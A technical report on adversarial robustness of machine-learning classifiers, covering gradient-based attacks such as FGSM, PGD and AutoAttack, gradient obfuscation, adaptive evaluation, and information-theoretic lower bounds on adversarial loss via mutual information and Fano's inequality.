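# Information-theoretic bounds on adversarial robustness: how tight they are and when adaptive attacks defeat them

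## Adversarial loss, attacks and guarantees

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to stay accurate when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Researchers assess it either by attacking the model and counting its errors or by proving a limit on the errors that any attack could cause. Some of these proofs use information theory, the mathematics of how much information one quantity contains about another. They use the amount of information that an altered input still contains about the correct answer, or that a model's replies give an attacker, to derive a limit on the model's error or on the attacker's effort. Such limits are often far from the errors that real attacks produce, and interpreting the gap requires knowing whether each number can be too high or too low.

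An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They shifted every pixel value by 0.007, which matches the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. For each value they chose the direction, up or down, that raised the network's loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person sees no difference between the two pictures. (The confidence figures come from the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the image.)

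Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results. Suppose an attacker shifts each of $n$ values by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size $m$. This raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$. With 100,000 values, an average weight size of 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the sum rises by 7. They hypothesized that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

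### The threat model and the adversarial loss

A claim of robustness must state its assumptions about the attacker, because any classifier fails if the attacker may replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. For images, the attacker can usually change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, written $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original input and $x'$ the altered one. The allowed inputs form a box around $x$, called a "ball". A malware author, by contrast, may change a program freely as long as it still works as malware, and a certificate for a language model's safety filter may cover attackers who add up to a fixed number of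 tokens (words or pieces of words), as Delattre and Cao (2025) explain in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*.

A white-box attacker knows the model and all its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the replies. Carlini and colleagues recommend that defenders assume a white-box attacker. They allow the defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying. Random numbers drawn fresh for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

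With the threat model fixed, the adversarial loss has an exact definition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, build their whole approach on it:

$$\text{adversarial loss} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{x' :\, \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution that inputs and labels come from. The formula finds the highest loss among the altered versions of each input inside the ball, then averages these losses over inputs. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the adversarial loss is the share of inputs on which some permitted change causes an error. Most papers report the complement, robust accuracy, so a robust accuracy of 46% is an adversarial loss of 54%.

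The maximum makes adversarial loss hard to measure. A few hundred random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but random sampling is a poor way to find a maximum. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. Checking every point in the ball is usually intractable for a real network, so evaluators search for points where the loss is high.

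### How attacks search for the maximum

The fast gradient sign method, the attack used in the panda example, takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the loss, and shifts every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, this step reaches the highest loss possible when no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the gradient can change direction along the step, so a single large step can miss the maximum.

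Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. (Despite the name, the attacker climbs the loss.) For the box-shaped ball it runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project back into the ball: reset any pixel that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value to the nearest permitted value.
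5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

With $\epsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, a pixel with original value 0.50 might have a random start of 0.52. If the gradient is positive, the first step raises it to 0.53. The second step raises it to 0.54, and the projection returns it to 0.53.

Mądry and colleagues ran several attacks against one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images, 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The network was the same in every run, so its adversarial loss stayed constant while the measured attack loss rose from 43.9% to 54.2%.

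PGD can stall on a local peak, so attackers also rerun it from new random starting points and keep the best result for each input. On a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 20 restarts of a 100-step attack lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%. Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist.

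*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced PGD's failures on some networks to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective. When a network assigns nearly all the probability to one class, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any decisions. When Croce and Hein divided the scores of one such network by a constant, PGD began to work again.

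AutoAttack is an ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any of the four breaks it. Combining attacks helps because a single attack can fail completely. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD but 0% under the other version. Different attacks also break different inputs. Another network kept between 20.44% and 79.28% accuracy against the four attacks separately, but 18.50% against all of them together.

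In 2020, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models from published defences, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. AutoAttack has since become a routine first test, but it is only a search and can miss adversarial examples. RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 defences by 2022, lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

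Some defences make random choices when they process an input, for instance by transforming the image at random first. The attacker knows the distribution of these choices but not the draw, so the quantity to maximize is the average loss over the draws. A gradient from one draw can point the wrong way for most of the others. The standard answer is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used against several published defences: draw the randomness $r$ many times at the same point and average the gradients,

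$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),y).$$

Croce and Hein average 20 gradients per step. Against one randomized defence whose authors had reported 52.8% accuracy, their attack left 26.3%.

### Adaptive attacks

An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence or revises it in response to the defence's outputs. A simple example is averaging gradients because the defence is random. Carlini and colleagues think any evaluation without adaptive attacks has very limited value, since existing attacks and their default settings come from work on earlier defences.

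Even an adaptive evaluation can overestimate robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them with known techniques, although nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation by their own authors. A common mistake in those evaluations was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without reworking it for the new one. More seriously, several evaluations used attacks that maximized a loss that did not track misclassification, so even a perfect search might have ended on an input the model still classified correctly. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is automatic, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because they offer it as a minimum test and not as the strongest possible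 attack.

### Measuring information

The bounds in the rest of this report use four ideas from information theory. Information is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

Entropy measures uncertainty. The entropy of a quantity $A$ that takes value $a$ with probability $p(a)$ is $H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits.

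Mutual information is the amount by which knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$: $I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A\mid B)$, where $H(A\mid B)$ is the average entropy of $A$ that remains once $B$ is known. If the result of a fair coin toss is sent over a line that reverses it 10% of the time, the receiver's uncertainty about the toss falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits.

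Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$, and is defined as $D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\log_2 \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$. It is 0.531 bits from the 90% coin to the fair coin but 0.737 bits in the other direction, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The mutual information between $A$ and $B$ is the KL divergence from their joint distribution to the distribution they would have if they were independent.

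The data processing inequality is the theorem that $I(A;C) \le I(A;B)$ if $C$ is produced from $B$ with no other access to $A$. If the result in the coin example passes through a second line, again with a 10% chance of a flip, the two lines together flip it 18% of the time, and the mutual information falls from 0.531 to 0.320 bits.

A classifier satisfies the theorem's condition because it sees the altered input $X'$ but never the true label $Y$, so its answer cannot carry more information about $Y$ than $X'$ does. An attacker who knows the label may violate the condition by making the alteration depend on it. The theorem then does not guarantee that $X'$ carries no more information about $Y$ than the original input did.

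### Upper limits, lower limits and their order

A certificate is a proved upper limit on the adversarial loss, valid for every attack in the threat model. One way to obtain it, which Delattre and Cao set out, uses the Lipschitz constant: the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input, with both changes measured as ordinary straight-line distance. If the correct class leads the runner-up by a margin $M$ and the constant is $L_f$, no change smaller than $M/(\sqrt{2}\,L_f)$ can alter the answer. With $M = 0.6$ and $L_f = 1$, that radius is 0.42. The share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose radius covers the threat model is the certified accuracy, and one minus that share is the certificate. (Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, leads to certificates by another route.)

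An impossibility bound is a proven lower limit on the adversarial loss of every defence of a given kind. Mądry and colleagues mention a simple one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker can change each by more than 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The grey image has zero mutual information with the label, so every classifier can only guess, and with ten equally common classes its adversarial loss is at least 90%. Fano's inequality extends this reasoning to attacks that leave some information about the label.

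For one model, one loss function, one set of inputs and one threat model, these quantities fall into a fixed order:

$$\text{measured attack loss} \;\le\; \text{adversarial loss} \;\le\; \text{certificate}$$

$$\text{impossibility bound} \;\le\; \text{adversarial loss}$$

The measured attack loss is the smallest term in the first line because an attack tests particular points in the ball, and the loss at any of them is at most the maximum over the ball. This inequality is no longer guaranteed if the attack goes outside the threat model, which is why Carlini and colleagues insist that anyone claiming to have broken a defence stay within its stated limits.

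When the measured loss is close to the certified bound, the two nearly determine the adversarial loss. Croce and Hein report such a case on MNIST with pixel changes of up to 0.3. One network kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a separate verification had proved that its accuracy under any such changes was at least 93.32%. Its adversarial loss on the test set is therefore between 6.04% and 6.68%, with about 64 of the 10,000 images unresolved.

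The two lines don't determine whether the measured attack loss or the impossibility bound is larger, and in practice either can be. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper that reported 70% accuracy with pixel changes of up to 0.7, measured against the one-step attack alone. The measured loss was therefore 30%, although the adversarial loss must be about 90% by the grey-image argument. The measured loss was so low because the attack was weak. With pixel changes limited to 0.3, the grey-image argument gives no lower limit, yet one of the MNIST defences that Croce and Hein tested fell to 0% accuracy, a measured loss of 100%. An impossibility bound applies to even the best possible defence, and a particular model may do far worse. If a certificate is below an impossibility bound, however, either one of the proofs contains an error or the two assume different threat models.

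A bound is sound if it holds for every attack it claims to cover. It is tight if some permitted case reaches it, and any remaining gap is called the slack. The grey-image bound is both sound and tight, since a classifier that always answers "3" reaches it, with an error of exactly 90% on balanced digits under any attack. Sound bounds are often loose. The quickest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers, which never gives too small a value. But for a linear network of 110 layers, Delattre and Cao put the true constant at about 235 and the product at about $10^{10}$. Using the product makes the certified radius about 40 million times smaller, so the certificate is true but useless. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that some bounds on a model's error on new data can also be valid but numerically loose.

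### Why a failed attack proves nothing by itself

The loss measured under an attack is only a lower bound on the adversarial loss. If an attack succeeds on 0.5% of inputs, the adversarial loss may be anything from 0.5% to 100%. For example, a defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded against it 100% of the time.

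The usual cause is gradient obfuscation, in which the defence makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial inputs. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on it. They defeated six of these completely and one in part. They also listed five warning signs, including a one-step attack doing better than an iterative one, an attacker without gradients doing better than one with them, and an attacker with no limit on the size of the change still failing on some inputs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that the five signs do not identify every case of obfuscation, so their absence does not prove that a defence is genuine, though researchers had begun to treat it as proof.

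A failed attack shows that an input is robust if the attack provably always finds the maximum loss. The fast gradient sign method does this for logistic regression, so if it fails on an input, every other attack within the same ball will fail too.

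## How mutual information limits the loss a classifier can achieve

No classifier can recover information about the label that an attack has removed from its input. We can turn this into a limit on the loss by modeling the attack as a noisy channel, which takes the true input $X$ and label $Y$ and produces an altered input $\tilde X$ with probability $a(\tilde x \mid x,y)$. The channel is deterministic if the attacker always makes the same change to the same input, and random if the attacker picks at random among several changes. The threat model is the set of permitted channels. If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, for example, the set contains every channel whose output always stays within that limit.

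This description leaves the adversarial loss unchanged. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) proves that averaging the worst loss in each input's ball gives the same number as taking the highest average loss over all permitted channels. Channels can also describe budgets that limit an average, such as a rule that the attacker may flip at most 10% of the bits on average. Such a rule doesn't give each input its own ball, so the adversarial loss is the highest expected loss over all permitted channels.

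### The lowest log loss under an attack

Most classifiers output a probability $q(y\mid\tilde x)$ for each label $y$. The log loss, also called the cross-entropy loss, is $-\log_2 q(y\mid\tilde x)$ for the correct label. The loss is 1 bit if the correct label gets a probability of 1/2, and 6.64 bits if it gets 0.01.

Now fix one permitted attack. Let $p(y\mid\tilde x)$ be the true posterior, which is the probability that the label is $y$ when this attack has produced $\tilde x$. Writing $-\log_2 q$ as $-\log_2 p + \log_2 (p/q)$ and averaging gives

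$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(Y\mid\tilde X)\big] = H(Y\mid\tilde X) + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde X}\Big[D\big(p(\cdot\mid\tilde X)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid\tilde X)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the classifier's probabilities equal the posterior. The lowest possible log loss under this attack is therefore

$$H(Y\mid\tilde X) = H(Y) - I(Y;\tilde X).$$

Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, define the conditional entropy of $Y$ for any loss function as the lowest expected loss that a decision rule can reach after seeing the input. They define the information in the input as the reduction in loss it brings. With log loss, both definitions agree with Shannon's.

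A classifier's adversarial loss is at least its loss under any single permitted attack. Applying this to the attack that leaves the least information gives the limit:

$$\text{adversarial log loss} \;\ge\; H(Y) - \min_{\text{permitted } a} I(Y;\tilde X).$$

No classifier whose only input is $\tilde X$ can beat this bound, even if it cleans up that input first, makes random choices, or was trained on the attack itself. The bound doesn't apply to a system with a second sensor that the attacker can't reach, because the second reading may carry information about the label that $\tilde X$ lacks. Any permitted attack gives a valid lower bound on the loss, so it isn't necessary to find the attack that minimizes the mutual information, though attacks that remove more information give higher bounds.

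Suppose, for the rest of this section, that $Y$ is a fair bit that the classifier normally sees without error, and that an attacker can flip the observed bit with probability up to 0.1. Flipping at the full rate leaves 0.531 bits of mutual information between $Y$ and the observed bit. Using different rates for 0s and 1s with the same average doesn't help the attacker, because mutual information is a convex function of the channel and the problem is symmetric in the two values. So no classifier can have an adversarial log loss below $1 - 0.531 = 0.469$ bits.

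### When a classifier can reach the limit

The derivation lets the attacker choose a channel first and then gives the classifier the correct posterior for that channel, an advantage it lacks in practice. In a real white-box attack, the classifier is fixed first and the attacker studies it. Moving second can't hurt the attacker, so the limit is valid, but it could be too low. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) describes the version in which the attacker moves first as the dual of the real game, and the inequality between the two as weak duality. The limit is tight when the order of moves makes no difference, and results that prove this are called minimax theorems.

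In the fair-bit example, the order makes no difference. A classifier that always assigns probability 0.9 to the observed bit loses 0.152 bits when the bit is correct and 3.322 bits when it is flipped. Its expected loss is highest at the full flip rate, where it is $0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 = 0.469$ bits, which equals the limit.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, trace the general result for log loss back at least to work by Topsøe in 1979. In their setting, a player states probabilities for an outcome while an opponent picks the outcome's distribution from a known set. If the set is closed and convex, then under very general conditions the lowest worst-case log loss the player can achieve equals the highest entropy in the set. Farnia and Tse extend the result to a player who sees an input before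 predicting the label. Because log loss has no upper limit, they also require that the best prediction change continuously with the distribution.

Convexity here means that the attacker may choose at random between two permitted attacks, which matters because the attack that removes the most information may have to be random. Take four equally likely data points on a line, with class A at −2 and 2 and class B at 0 and 10, and let the attacker move each point by up to 1. The attacker can send the A points to −1 and 1, and the B point at 0 to either place. If the B point always goes to −1, an input of −1 could come from either class but an input of 1 must come from A, and the conditional entropy is 0.5 bits. If the B point goes to each place half the time, the odds are two to one in favour of A at both places, and the conditional entropy rises to 0.689 bits.

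A classifier can match the larger number by giving class A a probability of 2/3 everywhere from −3 to 3 and assigning the point near 10 to class B with certainty. Its expected loss is 0.689 bits wherever the attacker moves the points. Considering only non-random attacks would give a limit of 0.5 bits, which is valid but 0.189 bits below the lowest loss a classifier can achieve.

*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm for this kind of calculation on any finite set of points from two classes. The algorithm builds a graph with one node per point and joins two nodes of opposite classes if the attacker can move both points to the same place. Let $q_v$ be the lowest probability that a classifier gives the correct label of point $v$, over all the places the attacker can move it. For each joined pair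 $u,v$, $q_u + q_v \le 1$, because the classifier's two probabilities sum to 1 at the shared place. Some classifier can achieve any set of values from 0 to 1 that meets these conditions, so the lowest adversarial log loss is the minimum of $-\sum_v p_v \log q_v$ under them, where $p_v$ is the probability of point $v$.

This is a convex problem, and its solution also yields the attacker's best strategy. For the four points on the line, the conditions are $q_{-2}+q_0\le 1$ and $q_2+q_0\le 1$. The solution assigns 2/3 to the A points and 1/3 to the B point at 0. Bhagoji and colleagues use a purpose-built algorithm to solve problems with 5,000 images per class in tens of seconds.

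They also solve one continuous case, in which each class has a Gaussian distribution and the two differ only in the sign of their means. The best attack shifts every input of a class by the same amount towards the other class, and the best classifier is linear. For example, if two equally common classes lie on a line, centred at −1 and 1 with standard deviation 1, an attacker who can move inputs by 0.5 brings the centres to −0.5 and 0.5. This raises the lowest possible error from 15.9% to 30.9%.

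Frank and Niles-Weed prove that the limit is tight far more generally. Their theorem covers two classes with any distribution of inputs, an attacker with a norm-bounded budget, and a broad family of losses. It allows any Borel-measurable classifier, which includes every function a neural network can compute. For the logistic loss, which belongs to this family and is the log loss for two classes, their expression for the attacker's best result reduces to $H(Y\mid\tilde X)$. They also prove that a best attack and a best classifier both exist.

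A second theorem in the same paper concerns transfer, the observation that inputs altered to fool one network often fool another. An attack that leaves the least possible information is a strongest attack against every optimal classifier. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this may explain transfer between trained networks, since a network whose adversarial loss is close to the minimum should be vulnerable to the same attack, though the theorem does not cover such networks. They also leave open how to calculate these attacks in general.

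A network with a fixed architecture may be unable to represent the optimal classifier. The limit still holds for such a network, but even perfect training may not reach it.

### From information to classification error

Log loss depends on how confident a classifier is, while robust accuracy depends only on whether its answer is right. Fano's inequality connects mutual information to the second measure. Let $K$ be the number of classes, let $p$ be the probability that a guess based on $\tilde X$ is wrong, and let $h(p)$ be the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The sharper form of the inequality is

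$$h(p) + p\log_2(K-1) \;\ge\; H(Y) - I(Y;\tilde X).$$

*Quantum information theory* contains a short proof that splits the uncertainty about the label into two questions: whether the guess is wrong and, if so, which of the other $K-1$ classes is correct. The first answer carries at most $h(p)$ bits. The second question arises only when the guess is wrong, which happens with probability $p$, and its answer then carries at most $\log_2(K-1)$ bits. Together the two answers determine the label, so $H(Y\mid\tilde X) \le h(p) + p\log_2(K-1)$.

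The more common form applies when all classes are equally likely:

$$p \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I(Y;\tilde X) + 1}{\log_2 K}.$$

*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) derives the simpler form of Fano's inequality from the sharper one by replacing $h(p)$ with its maximum of 1 bit and $K-1$ with $K$. Both replacements can only weaken the result, but they give the limit on the error directly, with no equation to solve.

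The replacements weaken the bound more in some cases than in others. If an attack leaves 1 bit of information about ten equally common classes, the common form gives an error of at least 39.8% and the sharper form at least 42.3%. For the grey-image attack, the sharper form gives the true minimum of 90%, but the common form gives only 69.9%. Scarlett and Cevher describe the weakening as minimal for moderate to large numbers of classes, but even with 1,000 classes and no information, the common form gives 90.0% instead of 99.9%.

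With two classes, the common form of Fano's inequality is useless because its lower bound on the error is never above zero. When the label is a fair bit, the sharper form gives $h(p) \ge 1 - I(Y;\tilde X)$, where $p$ is the error rate and $h$ is the binary entropy. In the running example, $h(p) \ge 0.469$, so the error rate is at least 10%. A classifier that repeats the observed bit achieves this rate.

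The sharper form of Fano's inequality is tight as a relation between entropy and error. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) states that, for any error up to $1-1/K$, some pair of label and guess reaches the largest conditional entropy the inequality allows, with wrong guesses spread evenly over the other classes. But a particular attack need not produce such a pair, and then the lowest achievable error may be well above Fano's limit.

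For two classes, conditional entropy also sets an upper limit on the best achievable error. *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) presents Fano's inequality, which gives the lower limit, alongside a result by Kovalevskij, which implies that the best error is at most half the conditional entropy in bits. If the conditional entropy is 0.469 bits, the best error is therefore between 10% and 23.5%. If an attacker flips the class-identifying bit 10% of the time, the error is 10%. If the attacker instead erases the bit 46.9% of the time, the same 0.531 bits of information remain, but the classifier must guess whenever the bit is missing and is wrong half of those times, so the error is 23.5%.

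The attack that removes the most information therefore doesn't always force the most errors. Flipping the bit 12% of the time leaves 0.471 bits, less than the blanking attack does, but causes fewer errors, at 12%. An analyst who cares about accuracy and knows the full distribution is better off computing the lowest possible error directly, as one minus the average probability of the most likely label.

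Under classification error, it can also matter who moves first. Suppose three equally likely points belong to three different classes, and the attacker can move any two of them to a shared location but never all three. A deterministic classifier must choose one label at each of the three shared locations, so it can fully protect at most one point, and its adversarial error is at least 2/3. If the attacker moves first and sends each point to one of its two shared locations at random, the best classifier is wrong only half the time. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels at each location also achieves an error of 1/2 on every point. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* shows more generally that randomized classifiers can come arbitrarily close to the dual value, which is the error when the attacker moves first and the classifier responds optimally.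 Under log loss, the classifier doesn't need to randomize because it can assign each possible label a probability of 1/2.

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, apply the common form to networks that first convert an input into a list of features and then classify the features. Their limit on the adversarial error uses the information that the features $Z$ contain about the whole input, at the worst permitted alteration, in place of the information about the label:

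$$p \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\min I(\tilde X;Z) + 1}{\log_2 K}.$$

The substitution is sound because the features can't contain more information about the label than about the input from which they were computed. It also lets the analyst calculate the information term without labels. But it loosens the limit. With ten classes, the limit falls to zero once the features keep 2.32 bits about the input, even if those bits describe the background or the lighting. A high value of $I(\tilde X;Z)$ therefore doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, although a low value rules one out.

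### Attacks that minimize information

The limit on log loss requires an attack that leaves little information. Yi, Mudumbai and Xu (2020), in *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning*, set out to derive the best one. In their formulation the attacker knows both the data $X$ and the quantity of interest $U$, which may be a class or a number. The attacker adds a perturbation $E$ so as to solve

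$$\min_{a(E\mid U,X)} I(U;X+E) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\|E\|^2\big] \le D.$$

The problem is provably convex whenever the set of permitted perturbations is convex, so any local minimum an algorithm finds is also a global minimum.

The problem closely resembles rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory behind lossy compression. An engineer compressing a recording accepts some average distortion and asks how few bits the copy must keep. The attacker also has a distortion budget and wants to leave as few bits as possible. Unlike the engineer, who distorts the quantity of interest itself, the attacker distorts data that depend on it.

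When the data are the quantity $U$ itself, the classical solution carries over. Suppose $U$ is Gaussian with variance 1 and the attacker has a budget of $D = 0.25$ in average squared change. Adding independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.25 leaves $\tfrac12\log_2 5 = 1.16$ bits of information. The best attack uses part of the budget to shrink the signal to 0.75 of its size and the rest to add independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.1875. The average squared change is still $0.0625 + 0.1875 = 0.25$, but the remaining information falls to $\tfrac12\log_2(1/0.25) = 1$ bit.

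For jointly Gaussian data, Yi and colleagues derive how the attacker should divide the budget. Rotating the data separates it into independent components with variances $\sigma_i^2$. The attacker allocates the same amount $\tau$ to every component with variance above $\tau$, erases the other components, and chooses $\tau$ to use up the budget. If $D_i$ is the amount allocated to component $i$, the remaining information is $\tfrac12\sum_i\log_2(\sigma_i^2/D_i)$.

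Yi and colleagues conclude that redundant copies make an attack much harder, but their formula supports this only when the attacker's total budget is fixed. Four exact copies of the Gaussian signal above form a single component of variance 4. If the total budget stays at 0.25, the remaining information rises from 1 bit to $\tfrac12\log_2 16 = 2$ bits. If the attacker instead has a budget of 0.25 for each copy, the total budget is 1, the remaining information is $\tfrac12\log_2 4 = 1$ bit, and the copies give no protection. The usual threat model for images is closer to the second case, because it lets the attacker change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$, however many pixels there are.

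The simulations also combine the effects of new information and redundancy. With 50 underlying quantities and a budget of 2.5, the remaining information rose about twentyfold as the number of measurements grew from 5 to 45. Much of that increase comes from new information, because each measurement up to the 50th adds information that the others don't contain. Between 55 and 95 measurements, where the additions are redundant, the remaining information rose by about a third.

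They also treat a binary case, in which the label and the data are single bits. Their theorem implies that the best attack leaves no information about the label if every combination of label and data bit has a positive probability, but this is wrong when the attacker's budget is small. Suppose the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the data bit agrees with it 90% of the time, and the attacker may flip 10% of bits. The best attack flips only correct bits, which lowers the agreement to 80% and leaves 0.278 bits of information. Reaching zero would take a budget of 40%. The error arises because the proof minimizes the information without requiring each flip probability to stay between 0 and 1. Their own numerical search does enforce this requirement, and it shows the information falling gradually as the budget grows.

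These results may not hold when the threat model is a ball, which limits the change to each input separately. An attacker with an average budget can make a large change to one input and none to the next. If the ball's squared radius is $D$, the average budget permits every attack that the ball does and more, so it may let the attacker remove more information. A lower bound on loss derived from the average budget can therefore be too high for attacks within the ball, including ordinary pixel-bounded attacks.

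### What a gap between the limit and a measured loss means

The identity for log loss also explains measured results. For any attack that someone has actually run,

$$\text{measured log loss} = \underbrace{H(Y) - I(Y;\tilde X)}_{\text{unavoidable under this attack}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde X}\big[D(p\,\|\,q)\big]}_{\text{due to this classifier}}.$$

Here $\tilde X$ comes from the attack in question, which may leave more information than the best attack would. The first term can therefore be smaller than the limit, but not larger.

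If the measured loss is below the limit, the attack was too weak, like the one-step attack that fell short of the grey-image limit. This follows without a minimax theorem or any knowledge of the classifier. If the measured loss is above the limit, the excess comes from the KL term, so the classifier's probabilities differ from the true posterior by at least that much on average over the inputs this attack produces. A better classifier may then reduce the loss, and where the limit is tight, some classifier can.

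One classifier for the fair bit always assigns probability 0.99 to the bit it observes. The following table breaks down its log loss, in bits, at four flip rates, all within the attacker's 10% budget.

| Flip rate | Unavoidable under this attack | Due to the classifier | Measured log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.141 | 0.006 | 0.147 |
| 6.86% | 0.361 | 0.108 | 0.469 |
| 8% | 0.402 | 0.143 | 0.545 |
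| 10% | 0.469 | 0.208 | 0.677 |

Under the full attack, the loss is 0.208 bits above the limit of 0.469 bits. The attack is the strongest one permitted, so the whole gap comes from overconfidence. The observed bit is right 90% of the time, but the classifier's confidence is 0.99. Lowering its confidence to 0.9 would remove the gap without changing any of its answers. Its error is 10% either way, which is the lowest possible, so an evaluation that reported only accuracy would not show the gap.

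At a flip rate of 2%, the loss is 0.322 bits below the limit. The classifier's confidence is nearly correct at this rate and adds only 0.006 bits to the loss. The loss is low because the attack used only a fifth of its budget. The gap of 0.322 bits understates the attack's weakness, because this classifier's adversarial loss is 0.677 bits, which is 0.530 bits more than the attack achieved.

A loss at or above the limit doesn't prove that the attack was strong, as the middle rows show. At a flip rate of 6.86%, the attack is weaker than permitted and the classifier is overconfident, but the two faults happen to cancel, so the measured loss equals the limit. At 8%, the loss is well above the limit, although the attack is still weaker than permitted.

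An attack can also cause a large loss without removing any information. If the threat model let the attacker flip the bit every time, the same classifier would lose 6.64 bits per input. The flipped bit would still determine the label, so the mutual information would be 1 bit and the unavoidable loss would be zero. A classifier designed for this attack would achieve that by reversing its answer. Attacks such as PGD try to increase the loss of one particular network, so their success is weak evidence of how much information they have removed.

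Bhagoji and colleagues compare trained networks with their exact minimum loss. In one test on clothing images, they measured a loss of 0.349 nats under attack, against an optimum of 0.305. Because the attack can only understate the adversarial loss, the network was at least 0.044 nats from optimal on those training images. They could calculate the optimum exactly because they treated a finite set of images as the whole distribution. For the wider population of images, the joint distribution of $Y$ and $\tilde X$ is unknown, so the mutual information must be estimated. If the estimate is too low, the calculated limit is too high, and a strong attack can look weak.

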